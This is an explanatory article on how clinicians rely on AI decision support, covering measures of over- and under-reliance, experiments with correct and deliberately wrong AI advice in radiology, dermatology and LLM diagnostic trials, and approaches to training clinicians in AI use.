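# Human-in-the-loop feedback and user training for safe collaboration between clinicians and AI

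## What it means for a clinician to rely on AI

With human-in-the-loop artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, a clinician reviews an AI system's output, or makes the decision herself, before that output takes effect. The system is usually clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. The clinician can accept, reject or change the advice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) lists the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization among the bodies that recommend such a review.

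AI advice is often right and sometimes wrong, so safety depends on how well the clinician handles it. Hospitals and developers try to improve this by training clinicians, explaining recommendations and stating how reliable they are, setting whether the clinician or the AI answers first, and passing feedback between clinicians and the system. They are aiming for what researchers call appropriate reliance, which is harder to define than the name suggests.

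### The systems

An image reader is an AI tool that analyses a scan or photograph and marks or scores what it finds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspicious regions and attaches a probability, and a radiologist or emergency doctor interprets the scan with those marks available.

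Risk alert software uses a hospital patient's record to estimate, for example, the chance that the patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software alerts a clinician, who decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment.

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions and write in ordinary language. Clinicians consult some of them directly, for example to ask what else could explain a set of symptoms or to get a summary of a long file before a visit. An LLM can also run in the background, checking what the clinician has already written and alerting them only when something looks wrong, such as a blood thinner prescribed to a patient whose history mentions a bleeding ulcer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the hope that an LLM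 used this way will be a second reader that catches what the clinician misses, but notes that a second reader is little help if it fails on the same cases.

These systems differ in when they appear and in what it takes to ignore them. An alert may appear before the clinician has thought about the patient. A consulted assistant helps only clinicians who open it, while a checker runs after the clinician has committed to a view.

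Clinical AI does not always have a person in the loop. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) separates human-in-the-loop use from three other ways of running the same software. In silent deployment, or shadow mode, the system runs on real patients but nobody treating them sees its output. In human-on-the-loop use, the system starts an action and staff review it afterwards. In automated use, the system does the task and passes on only the cases that meet set criteria. A sepsis model could run in any of these ways, and the paper does not treat more automation as the natural goal.

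### What the clinician in the loop is supposed to do

AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the ideal as combining the efficiency of AI with human judgement and awareness of context. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) emphasises that the clinician in the room presumably knows the patient and the local health system, while a regulator approving the product at a distance does not. For example, a doctor may know that a patient's heart rate is alarming because they have just climbed a flight of stairs, or that the hospital's scanner produces a smudge in one corner.

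How much safety human oversight adds depends on what counts as success. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over once the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the overseer must notice a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, where people intervene when outputs are wrong, leave correct ones unchanged, and so do better than either the person or the AI would alone.

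Human oversight of clinical AI assumes that the clinician looks at the output, can tell whether it is right, and acts on her conclusion.

People most readily take it for granted that the clinician will look. AHRQ points to decades of research on automation in which people monitored reliable systems poorly. As a system improves, there are fewer errors to find and attention drifts more. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that time pressure and institutional constraints often reduce oversight to superficial review and quick approval. They add that a design that needs continuous human attention is unrealistic in many low- and middle-income countries, where one clinician may care for a very large number of patients. Their argument is about institutions and they don't measure how often reviews fail, but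 the mechanism they describe is plausible enough.

To tell whether an AI tool is right, clinicians need something to check its output against. They can judge the individual case, up to a point, but not the system itself. In Toro-Tobon's example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. She has her own reading of the image and her knowledge of the patient, but probably no idea why the tool disagrees. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians who use AI during endoscopy may be unable to inspect the training data, or to detect on their own that the system's performance has drifted since the hospital bought it.

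Acting has drawbacks too. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may undergo a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she faces liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* reports four conditions that van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Clinicians need time to look at an output and knowledge to tell whether it is right. The other two conditions concern acting, which suggests how much can go wrong after a clinician has correctly spotted an error.

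A clinician stops a wrong AI output only if she examines it, recognises the error and overrides it, so the losses at each step compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she properly examines nine outputs in ten, recognises seven in ten of the wrong ones she examines, and overrides nine in ten of the errors she recognises. Of every 100 wrong outputs, she stops about 57 (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9). The other 43 or so reach the patient, although no single step looks alarming. Good advice can be lost in the same way, as when a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert unread.

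### Trust and reliance

Reliance is what a clinician does with a system's advice, and researchers measure it by whether the clinician's decision follows that advice. Trust is the clinician's belief that the system is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The two are related but don't always match. A doctor may distrust a tool and follow it anyway because the waiting room is full. Another may rate a tool highly mainly because it tends to agree with him.

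Safe use of AI requires appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. High trust or frequent reliance is not enough. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. With the thyroid nodule, overriding the flag is appropriate if the nodule is a cyst and under-reliance if it is a cancer, even though the endocrinologist acts the same way in both cases. The definitions depend on whether the advice is correct, which she does not know at the time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output with too little scrutiny, is therefore only one cause of over-reliance, since a clinician can also study a hard case carefully and still follow wrong advice.

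Simple counts of agreement are hard to interpret. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often participants changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score very high on both agreement and accuracy without judging any of the cases themselves.

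Hospitals that monitor their own systems have the same problem. Poursoltan and colleagues note that clinicians may barely edit AI-drafted text because the drafts are good or because they aren't reading them carefully. When a human reviewer and the AI disagree, either may be wrong. In one study they cite, AI systems extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human reviewers.

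### Two measures of reliance

In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that focus on cases where advice can make a difference. In their procedure, the clinician answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer.

*Relative AI reliance* is the proportion of cases in which the clinician switches to the correct answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the proportion in which the clinician keeps the correct answer when their first answer was right and the AI was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1. A clinician who scores 1 on both ends up with the correct answer in all of these cases.

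Take 100 cases, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a lesion is malignant. The clinician alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. Relative AI reliance is 0.5 and relative self-reliance is 0.6.

| Clinician's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 (0.6 × 10) |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 (0.5 × 20) |
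| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 76 |

The final score is 60 + 10 + 6 = 76. This is higher than the clinician's score alone (70), but lower than the AI's alone (80) and far below the 90 cases in which at least one of them had the right answer. Whether a hospital calls this a success depends on whether it compares the result with the clinician alone or the AI alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports the same pattern for LLMs on complex medical reasoning tasks, with clinicians improving when they use the AI but scoring below the AI alone. A score above 80 is possible only because the clinician is right about 10 of the patients the AI gets wrong.

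The sum assumes that the clinician stays right when she and the AI are both right, and stays wrong when both are wrong. This is reasonable for a yes-or-no question, since agreement gives her little cause to think again. It is less reasonable for an open list of diagnoses, because she and the AI can give different wrong answers, and the disagreement may lead her to re-examine the patient and reach a third answer that is correct. If that happened in two of the ten cases that both got wrong, the score would be 78.

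Under the assumption, the result follows from one line:

Final score = 60 + (10 × relative self-reliance) + (20 × relative AI reliance)

In this example, raising relative AI reliance by 0.1 adds two correct cases, while raising relative self-reliance by 0.1 adds one, because cases where only the AI is right are twice as common as cases where only the clinician is right. Perfect relative self-reliance would lift the score from 76 to 80, the same as the AI's score. Perfect relative AI reliance, with relative self-reliance still at 0.6, would lift it to 86. A clinician who accepts all advice has relative AI reliance of 1 and relative self-reliance of 0, and also scores 80. One who ignores all advice scores 70.

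The total can also rise even as serious errors increase. Suppose the hospital urges its clinicians to be more open to the AI, and relative AI reliance rises to 0.8 while relative self-reliance drops to 0.3. The score rises to 79, but the clinician now abandons a correct answer because of the AI's advice in seven cases instead of four. If those seven errors are missed cancers and the new gains are mostly avoided biopsies, patients may be worse off despite the higher score.

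A better AI also does not close the gap by itself. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises to 90 out of 100 cases, with 66 that both get right, 4 that only the clinician gets right, 24 that only the AI gets right and 6 that neither does. If the clinician still switches to the AI's correct answer half the time when she is wrong, and still keeps her own correct answer 60% of the time when the AI is wrong, she now gets about 80 cases right. That is four more than before, but she is now nearly ten cases behind the AI instead of four, because more of the benefit depends on her willingness to switch.

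Real clinicians' reliance on AI can differ greatly from the values in the example. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 223 dermatologists classified 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after AI advice. When the dermatologist was wrong at first and the advice was right, the dermatologist switched 139 times out of 1,384, a relative AI reliance of 10%. When the dermatologist was right at first and the advice was wrong, the dermatologist kept the original answer 487 times out of 569, a relative self-reliance of 86%.

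In total, the dermatologists gained 139 correct answers and lost 82. The net gain of 57 over some 5,350 decisions is about one percentage point, the average improvement that Küper and colleagues report. If the dermatologists had switched in half of the cases where they were wrong and the advice was right, the gain would have been about 11 points by the same calculation. The researchers controlled when the advice would be wrong, so the mix of cases differs from that in a clinic. Still, the loss in this experiment came overwhelmingly from correct advice that went unused, so a warning against blind faith in AI would have addressed the smaller problem.

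### Why the first answer matters

Both measures sort cases by what the clinician thought before the advice arrived. Without that record, persuasion and coincidence look the same.

As the 100 cases show, a study that records only the AI's advice and the final answer makes the harm from advice look larger than it was and the wasted benefit look smaller. The AI was wrong in 20 cases, and the final answer was also wrong in 14 of them, so over-reliance appears to be 70%. Yet in ten of those 14 the clinician had made the same mistake unaided, so the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one only four times. The AI was right in the other 80 cases and the clinician ended up wrong in ten, so under-reliance appears to be 12.5%. But she had already got most of those 80 right unaided, and when her first answer was wrong, she rejected the correct advice half the time.

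A comparison group that works without AI would give a fair estimate of the overall effect: 70 correct answers without AI against 76 with it. But the net gain of six could come from six corrections and no harm, or from 16 corrections and ten right answers abandoned, and these two cases call for opposite remedies.

In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies had participants answer before they saw the advice. However, 20 of the 22 also used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, so the results are weak evidence of what a consultant radiologist does at the end of a shift. Asking for a first answer also changes the behavior being studied, because it makes people think before they see the advice, which many clinical tools don't require.

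In routine care, clinicians often have not formed an answer of their own before they see the AI's output. A sepsis alert, for example, may be the reason a doctor considers sepsis at all. A tool that checks a clinician's work in the background is an exception, because her note already records her view when the flag appears. Even then, someone has to establish what the right answer was, which is harder for a risk alert than for a skin lesion that has been biopsied. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that treatment prompted by a correct alert may prevent the predicted event, which can make the alert look like a false alarm in the hospital's data.

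## How clinicians respond to correct and incorrect advice

To measure both errors of reliance, accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, researchers choose patients whose diagnosis they know and decide in advance which cases will come with wrong advice. Often there is no working AI tool, and the researchers write its output themselves. Those experiments measure how clinicians react to advice they believe comes from AI.

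### Following wrong advice

In the best-known study, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers did so for 81.3% and 24.8%, and the most experienced for 82.3% and 45.5%.

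The 60-point drop probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. Readers saw a suggestion in both cases, so the 79.7% includes any help from correct suggestions. Unaided accuracy probably lay between the two figures. Even so, 19.8% is hard to explain unless many readers adopted a suggested category they would not have chosen themselves.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on the same brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

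Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that underlines sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and then suggests a diagnosis. Ten clinicians in training and 11 fully trained clinicians each reviewed four real cases, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. The tool was wrong in 10 of the 42 decisions it supported. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. When the tool was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 68.75% to 0% among clinicians in training but rose from 56.25% to 66.67% among fully trained clinicians.

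These percentages come from very few decisions, with the 0% being none out of four and the 66.67% being four out of six. The difference in pattern between the two groups was statistically significant, but the overall drop from 62.5% to 40.0% was not. In one of the two cases with wrong advice, the researchers had also forgotten to delete a sentence stating that the child had autism. Only two of the six clinicians who saw that case with the tool got it right, compared with three of six without it. The tool did not help much when it was correct either, since clinicians working without it were right 66.67% of the time. The result for trainees fits the mammography experiment, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

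### Passing over correct advice

Küper and colleagues also set out to study over-reliance. They showed each dermatologist 24 classifications, five of them deliberately wrong, and said the AI was 80% accurate. But under-reliance was far more common, with a relative AI reliance of only 10%.

The scoring explains part of that low figure. Dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and any rating from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion after the AI's warning had taken the advice seriously, but her answer still counted as wrong. But on average, dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating, and very slightly further when it was correct.

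Other specialties show a milder version of the same pattern. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy images. Participants answered, saw the advice and answered again. The advice was right about 80% of the time in the five experiments for which the paper gives a figure. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants kept that answer 72% of the time.

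Cabitza and colleagues report the two errors, rejecting correct advice and following incorrect advice, as log-odds. Converted to probabilities, these imply that participants changed their answer in roughly a third of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept it in more than 80% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but by 3.5 according to its results.

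The spinal X-ray study was the exception. Its participants switched in 44% of disagreements, the highest share of the six studies, and gained the most, about 9 points, even though the AI was less accurate than the average participant. A less accurate AI can help if it is right on some of the images the reader gets wrong and the reader can tell which. But this study had only seven specialists and 12 images.

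Cabitza and colleagues also calculate an overall score of 0.28 for appropriate reliance, which they class as poor. The score makes reliance look worse than it was because, when the clinician and AI are both right, it gives credit only if the clinician's confidence then rises. A radiologist who was already correct and completely confident gets no credit when the AI is also correct.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, whereas background information about the patient did. The paper attributes the lack of improvement from AI to two mistakes in how radiologists updated their beliefs. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

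An example with invented numbers shows how the mistakes combine. Suppose the chance of pneumonia is 50% before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist's reading alone would put the odds at three to one in favour, and the AI's alone would put them at four to one against. If the readings were independent, she should multiply the odds, which gives 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, or a 43% chance of pneumonia. But both readings are of the same image. If the AI's reading already accounts for everything she noticed, and weighs it better, hers adds nothing and the chance is 20%. Treating the two as independent then gives her own reading too much weight. If she also discounts the AI's odds to two to one against, she gets 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, or a 60% chance, and reports pneumonia.

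If a clinician and an AI both base their readings on the same shadow on a scan and they agree, a clinician who ignores this overlap will be too confident because she counts the shadow twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows theoretically that extra information never harms a decision-maker who weighs it correctly, but can harm one who ignores such overlap.

### Physicians with a chatbot

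In the experiments described so far, clinicians were shown the advice automatically, whereas with an LLM they have to ask for it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that prompted much of the later work on LLMs and physicians. The trial included 50 US physicians in general specialties, 26 fully qualified and 24 in residency, recruited in late 2023. All of them could use their usual references, such as Google and the medical encyclopaedia UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus.

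Each physician had an hour to complete up to six vignettes. The researchers had adapted these from real cases that had never been public, so GPT-4's training data could not have included them. For each vignette, the physician listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group it came from.

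The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Physicians with GPT-4 also spent 82 seconds less per case after adjustment. Both differences could have been due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score over three runs was 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

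This resembles under-reliance, but we can't tell from the scores whether physicians rejected good answers or never received them. The researchers gave GPT-4 the full vignette and a prompt they had refined over several rounds, while the physicians had no training and could ask whatever they liked. The grading may also have favoured GPT-4, because answers earned points for every finding listed for and against each diagnosis, and people write less under time pressure. The confidence interval on the 16 points is also wide, from 2 to 30. Goh and colleagues suggested training physicians in prompting or building tested prompts into clinical software.

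A second experiment did record physicians' initial answers. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest symptoms and asked four multiple-choice questions. After answering each of the first two, physicians saw a ready-made response from GPT-4. For the other two, they could ask GPT-4 their own questions. They could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians whose patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% among those whose patient was a Black woman.

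Physicians change their minds when they see a specific answer to a specific question. Most of the gain came on the first question, where only 12% had initially chosen to send the patient to the emergency department and 62% had preferred a stress test within two or three days. However, the experiment used a single case and had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. It also provides little evidence about how physicians respond to wrong advice. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have reinforced most physicians' initial mistake.

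### What makes clinicians more or less likely to follow advice

Experience protected readers from wrong suggestions in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, but it also makes clinicians less open to correct ones. Among the dermatologists, those with more years of practice relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy rose by about one point both for those with up to five years of experience and for those with more. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that neither years of experience, subspecialty nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit. In a later trial, physicians who had received AI training still followed wrong LLM advice.

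The effect of clinicians' confidence is less clear. Küper and colleagues expected trust in the AI to matter less to dermatologists who were sure of their first answer, but found no such effect. However, they measured confidence indirectly, by how close the slider was to either end. Whether the clinician's confidence is justified may matter more, because someone who is wrongly sure of herself will discount advice when she most needs it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper on how people update beliefs after AI recommendations, discusses research in which the value of AI to people of equal ability depended on how well they judged their own ability.

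Advice also changes confidence. In the autism study, clinicians were about as confident when the tool was wrong as when it was right. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement, which suggests that they felt reassured without looking at the image again.

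Reassurance from an AI is dangerous when the clinician and the AI are both wrong, an error that *AI and XAI second opinion* calls false confirmation. In 546 cases, the dermatologist's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong, and the dermatologist ended up with the correct answer in three of them. The dermatologist had already made the mistake, and the advice gave them no reason to reconsider. False confirmation happened over six times as often as a dermatologist dropping a correct answer.

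Wrong advice is probably more persuasive when it is plausible or the case is difficult. In the aneurysm experiment, the false marks included normal variants of the arteries, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a branch begins, which a beginner could easily mistake for an aneurysm. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice said the fluent wording of LLM answers could be a source of bias. None of these experiments compared plausible with implausible errors on the same patients. Küper and colleagues picked their wrong classifications at random, without regard to difficulty, so some may have been easy to dismiss.

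None of the experiments varied workload. *From model failure to system harm* argues that reliance needs testing under realistic workload and error rates. Workload could raise or lower reliance. To save time, a tired doctor may either accept a suggestion or dismiss it, as clinicians in Kenya may have done when they ignored alerts.

### Differences between individuals

Averages can hide opposite responses to AI advice among clinicians. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* describes an experiment in which clinicians set radiation doses for cancer patients before and after receiving AI advice. Most statistical tests found no significant shift in the doses overall, yet the clinicians changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer patients and 47% for liver cancer patients. In the lung cancer group, one clinician changed every decision and two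 changed none.

Such differences persist in routine work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off, but large differences between radiologists remained after years of use. The early fall might mean that radiologists had learned when the tool was right or that they had stopped checking it, and agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which.

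The same remedy may not suit every clinician in a hospital. A warning about AI errors may help those who accept all of the AI's advice, but it gives those who accept none another reason to keep rejecting it.

### Which error is the greater problem

A clinician can lose a correct answer only where she was right and the AI wrong, and can miss a correction only where she was wrong and the AI right. The cases that both get right count equally towards each one's accuracy, so:

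Cases only the AI gets right − cases only the clinician gets right = AI's correct cases − clinician's correct cases

On their own, the dermatologists were right 64% of the time and the AI 79%. Only the AI was right in 1,384 cases and only the dermatologist in 569, so there were more than twice as many opportunities for under-reliance as for over-reliance. An expert who is more accurate than the tool has more opportunities to over-rely on it than to under-rely.

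The share of wrong outputs, which researchers choose in an experiment, also affects whether over-reliance or under-reliance causes more errors. The dermatologists wrongly rejected 29% of the AI's correct outputs, while 7% of its wrong outputs led them to give up a correct answer. At those rates, four in five outputs would have to be wrong before over-reliance caused more errors than under-reliance. But the advice would stop improving overall accuracy once about 30% of outputs were wrong, because correct outputs raised accuracy by about 3 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 7. Dratsch and colleagues used the same share of wrong outputs in their last 40 mammograms.

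In the mammography experiment, which error looks worse depends on the share of suggestions that are wrong. The table applies the inexperienced readers' error rates to 100 mammograms.

| Wrong suggestions | Reader's errors after wrong suggestions | Reader's errors after correct suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 14 |
| 20 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 19 |

Over-reliance appears to be the main danger when 30 suggestions are wrong, but when only five are wrong, most of the errors come from readers who rejected a correct suggestion. The calculation assumes that readers behave the same way at every error rate, which is doubtful because people tend to check a system less when it is almost always right.

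An experiment with no wrong AI outputs cannot detect over-reliance. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested emergency physicians on X-rays of collapsed lungs, using only cases that the AI had read correctly. After the AI's alert, physicians ordered a CT scan for about two-thirds of the subtle cases they had first missed. The paper acknowledges that this design cannot address automation bias.

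Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. Cabitza and colleagues call disuse the more consequential failure based on the number of missed corrections, not on harm to patients. Over-reliance arguably deserves more weight, because a patient whose doctor abandons a correct diagnosis on the AI's advice is worse off than if the hospital had never bought the tool. When a doctor ignores good advice, the patient is no worse off than without the tool. A hospital answerable for the tool has good reason to care about this difference, but a patient whose doctor dismisses a cancer the AI flagged still goes undiagnosed.

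The evidence suggests that when a tool is more accurate than the specialists using it, under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance. Inexperienced readers are much more prone to over-reliance than specialists are, and the harm it does depends on how often the tool is wrong.

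## What training clinicians to use AI achieves

Training could reduce clinicians' over-reliance or under-reliance on AI, but it could also replace one with the other. To avoid this, a course has to make clinicians better at telling the AI's good advice from its bad advice, not just more or less willing to accept it.

### What the training contains

AI literacy training covers what AI systems can do, how they fail, how to query them and how to check their output. Physicians in two trials in Pakistan first completed 20 hours of this training, which covered the capabilities of LLMs, prompt engineering (writing questions and instructions that get better answers from an LLM) and critical evaluation of the answers. It also covered how to recognise AI errors, according to the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), whose researchers ran the trials. *The Impact of Large Language Models on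 Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the first trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, gives a minimum of 10 hours, with hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating answers.

Teaching clinicians to write better prompts can prevent some errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave six LLMs 300 vignettes, each with one false detail, such as a wrong laboratory value. On average, the LLMs elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers. Prompts designed to prevent this reduced the rate to 44%. A clinician who learned to write such prompts would avoid about a third of these errors but would still have to catch the rest. She would also need to know that if her own notes contain a mistake, an LLM can respond by confidently describing a condition the patient doesn't have.

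Checking an AI's answer means comparing it with other evidence. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* presents the hypothesis that students with more AI literacy consult guidelines, go back to the original evidence and look for counterexamples, while students with less judge an answer by how smooth, complete and confident it sounds. The first group's checks are sensible, but they take time, and a doctor who verifies every line loses much of the reason for using AI.

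A clinician can learn in a lecture how AI tools tend to fail and still be no better at using the one on her ward. She may know that image-reading tools produce false alarms without knowing that this one mistakes skin folds for a collapsed lung. Practising with the tool can teach her that, provided someone tells her afterwards which outputs were wrong. But an accurate tool makes few errors on ordinary cases, so she may not see any while practising. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, she has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no errors in 20 cases.

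Trainers can get around this by choosing or planting the errors. *Do as AI say* (2021) suggested that clinicians work through a library of test cases selected to show a system's strengths and weaknesses before using it, and called how to do this in practice an open research question. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) extends the idea to people already using AI at work. It cites simulated phishing, in which an employer sends staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. Unlike a phishing test, a clinical version needs someone to withdraw the wrong advice before it affects a patient.

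The proportion of planted errors also matters. If half the advice in the practice set is wrong, a clinician may learn to distrust a tool that errs one time in twenty. She would then spot more errors but also reject more correct advice, and rejecting correct advice is already the larger problem for many specialists. Telling her the tool's real error rate may not fix this, because she may remember the errors better than the rate.

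Trainees also use AI when caring for real patients, and supervisors can teach from these cases. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin described a method for doing this called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI use). Suppose a resident reports that ChatGPT suggested a pulmonary embolism in a breathless patient. The supervisor asks what she thinks the diagnosis is and how she used ChatGPT to reach it. He then asks for her evidence, including the patient's findings and her reasons for believing the AI. He gives feedback on her reasoning, teaches whatever was missing and recommends how she should use AI next time.

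DEFT-AI reveals the resident's own thinking, which the AI's answer would otherwise hide. It works only if supervisors can spot errors themselves, and a senior doctor who rarely uses LLMs may know less than the resident about how they fail.

### Trained physicians with and without ChatGPT

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at LUMS ran both of the Pakistani trials. The first, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, took place between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 60 licensed physicians, all of whom had completed the training, to use either GPT-4o plus conventional resources or conventional resources alone, and 58 finished. The second group could consult PubMed, Google with its AI summaries turned off, and any other source except an LLM.

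Each physician had 75 minutes to complete up to six vignettes. Graders scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them, as in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o did not clearly save them time.

This is a very large effect, and even the lower end of the interval would matter if it carried over from written cases to the clinic. But even after 20 hours of training, physicians using GPT-4o scored 11.5 points lower than GPT-4o alone (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5), so they were not getting all the benefit available from it.

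LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi said these involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of those wins must be luck, since scores vary from one answer to the next. But if a good share are real, a physician who simply copied GPT-4o's answers would raise her average score but do worse on patients with warning signs.

### Trained physicians with wrong advice

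The second trial tested what happens when the AI is wrong. It ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed the 20-hour training, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, with a ready-made GPT-4o recommendation available for each. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

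Nobody had to read the recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians who received AI advice with no inserted errors scored 84.9% on average, while those who received some advice with inserted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the single most likely diagnosis, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. If all 22 physicians in each group answered all six vignettes, the first group got about 119 of 132 diagnoses right and the second about 100. The researchers had inserted errors into the advice for 66 of the second group's answers, so the errors led to roughly 19 fewer correct diagnoses out of those 66.

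The 14-point drop is an average over six vignettes, only three of which came with wrong advice. If scores on the other three stayed the same, scores on the vignettes with wrong advice fell by about 28 points. If, in addition, only the 70% who consulted ChatGPT were affected, their scores on those vignettes fell by about 40 points. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, a physician who notices one planted error may start to doubt the correct recommendations too, which would lower her score on the vignettes with correct advice.

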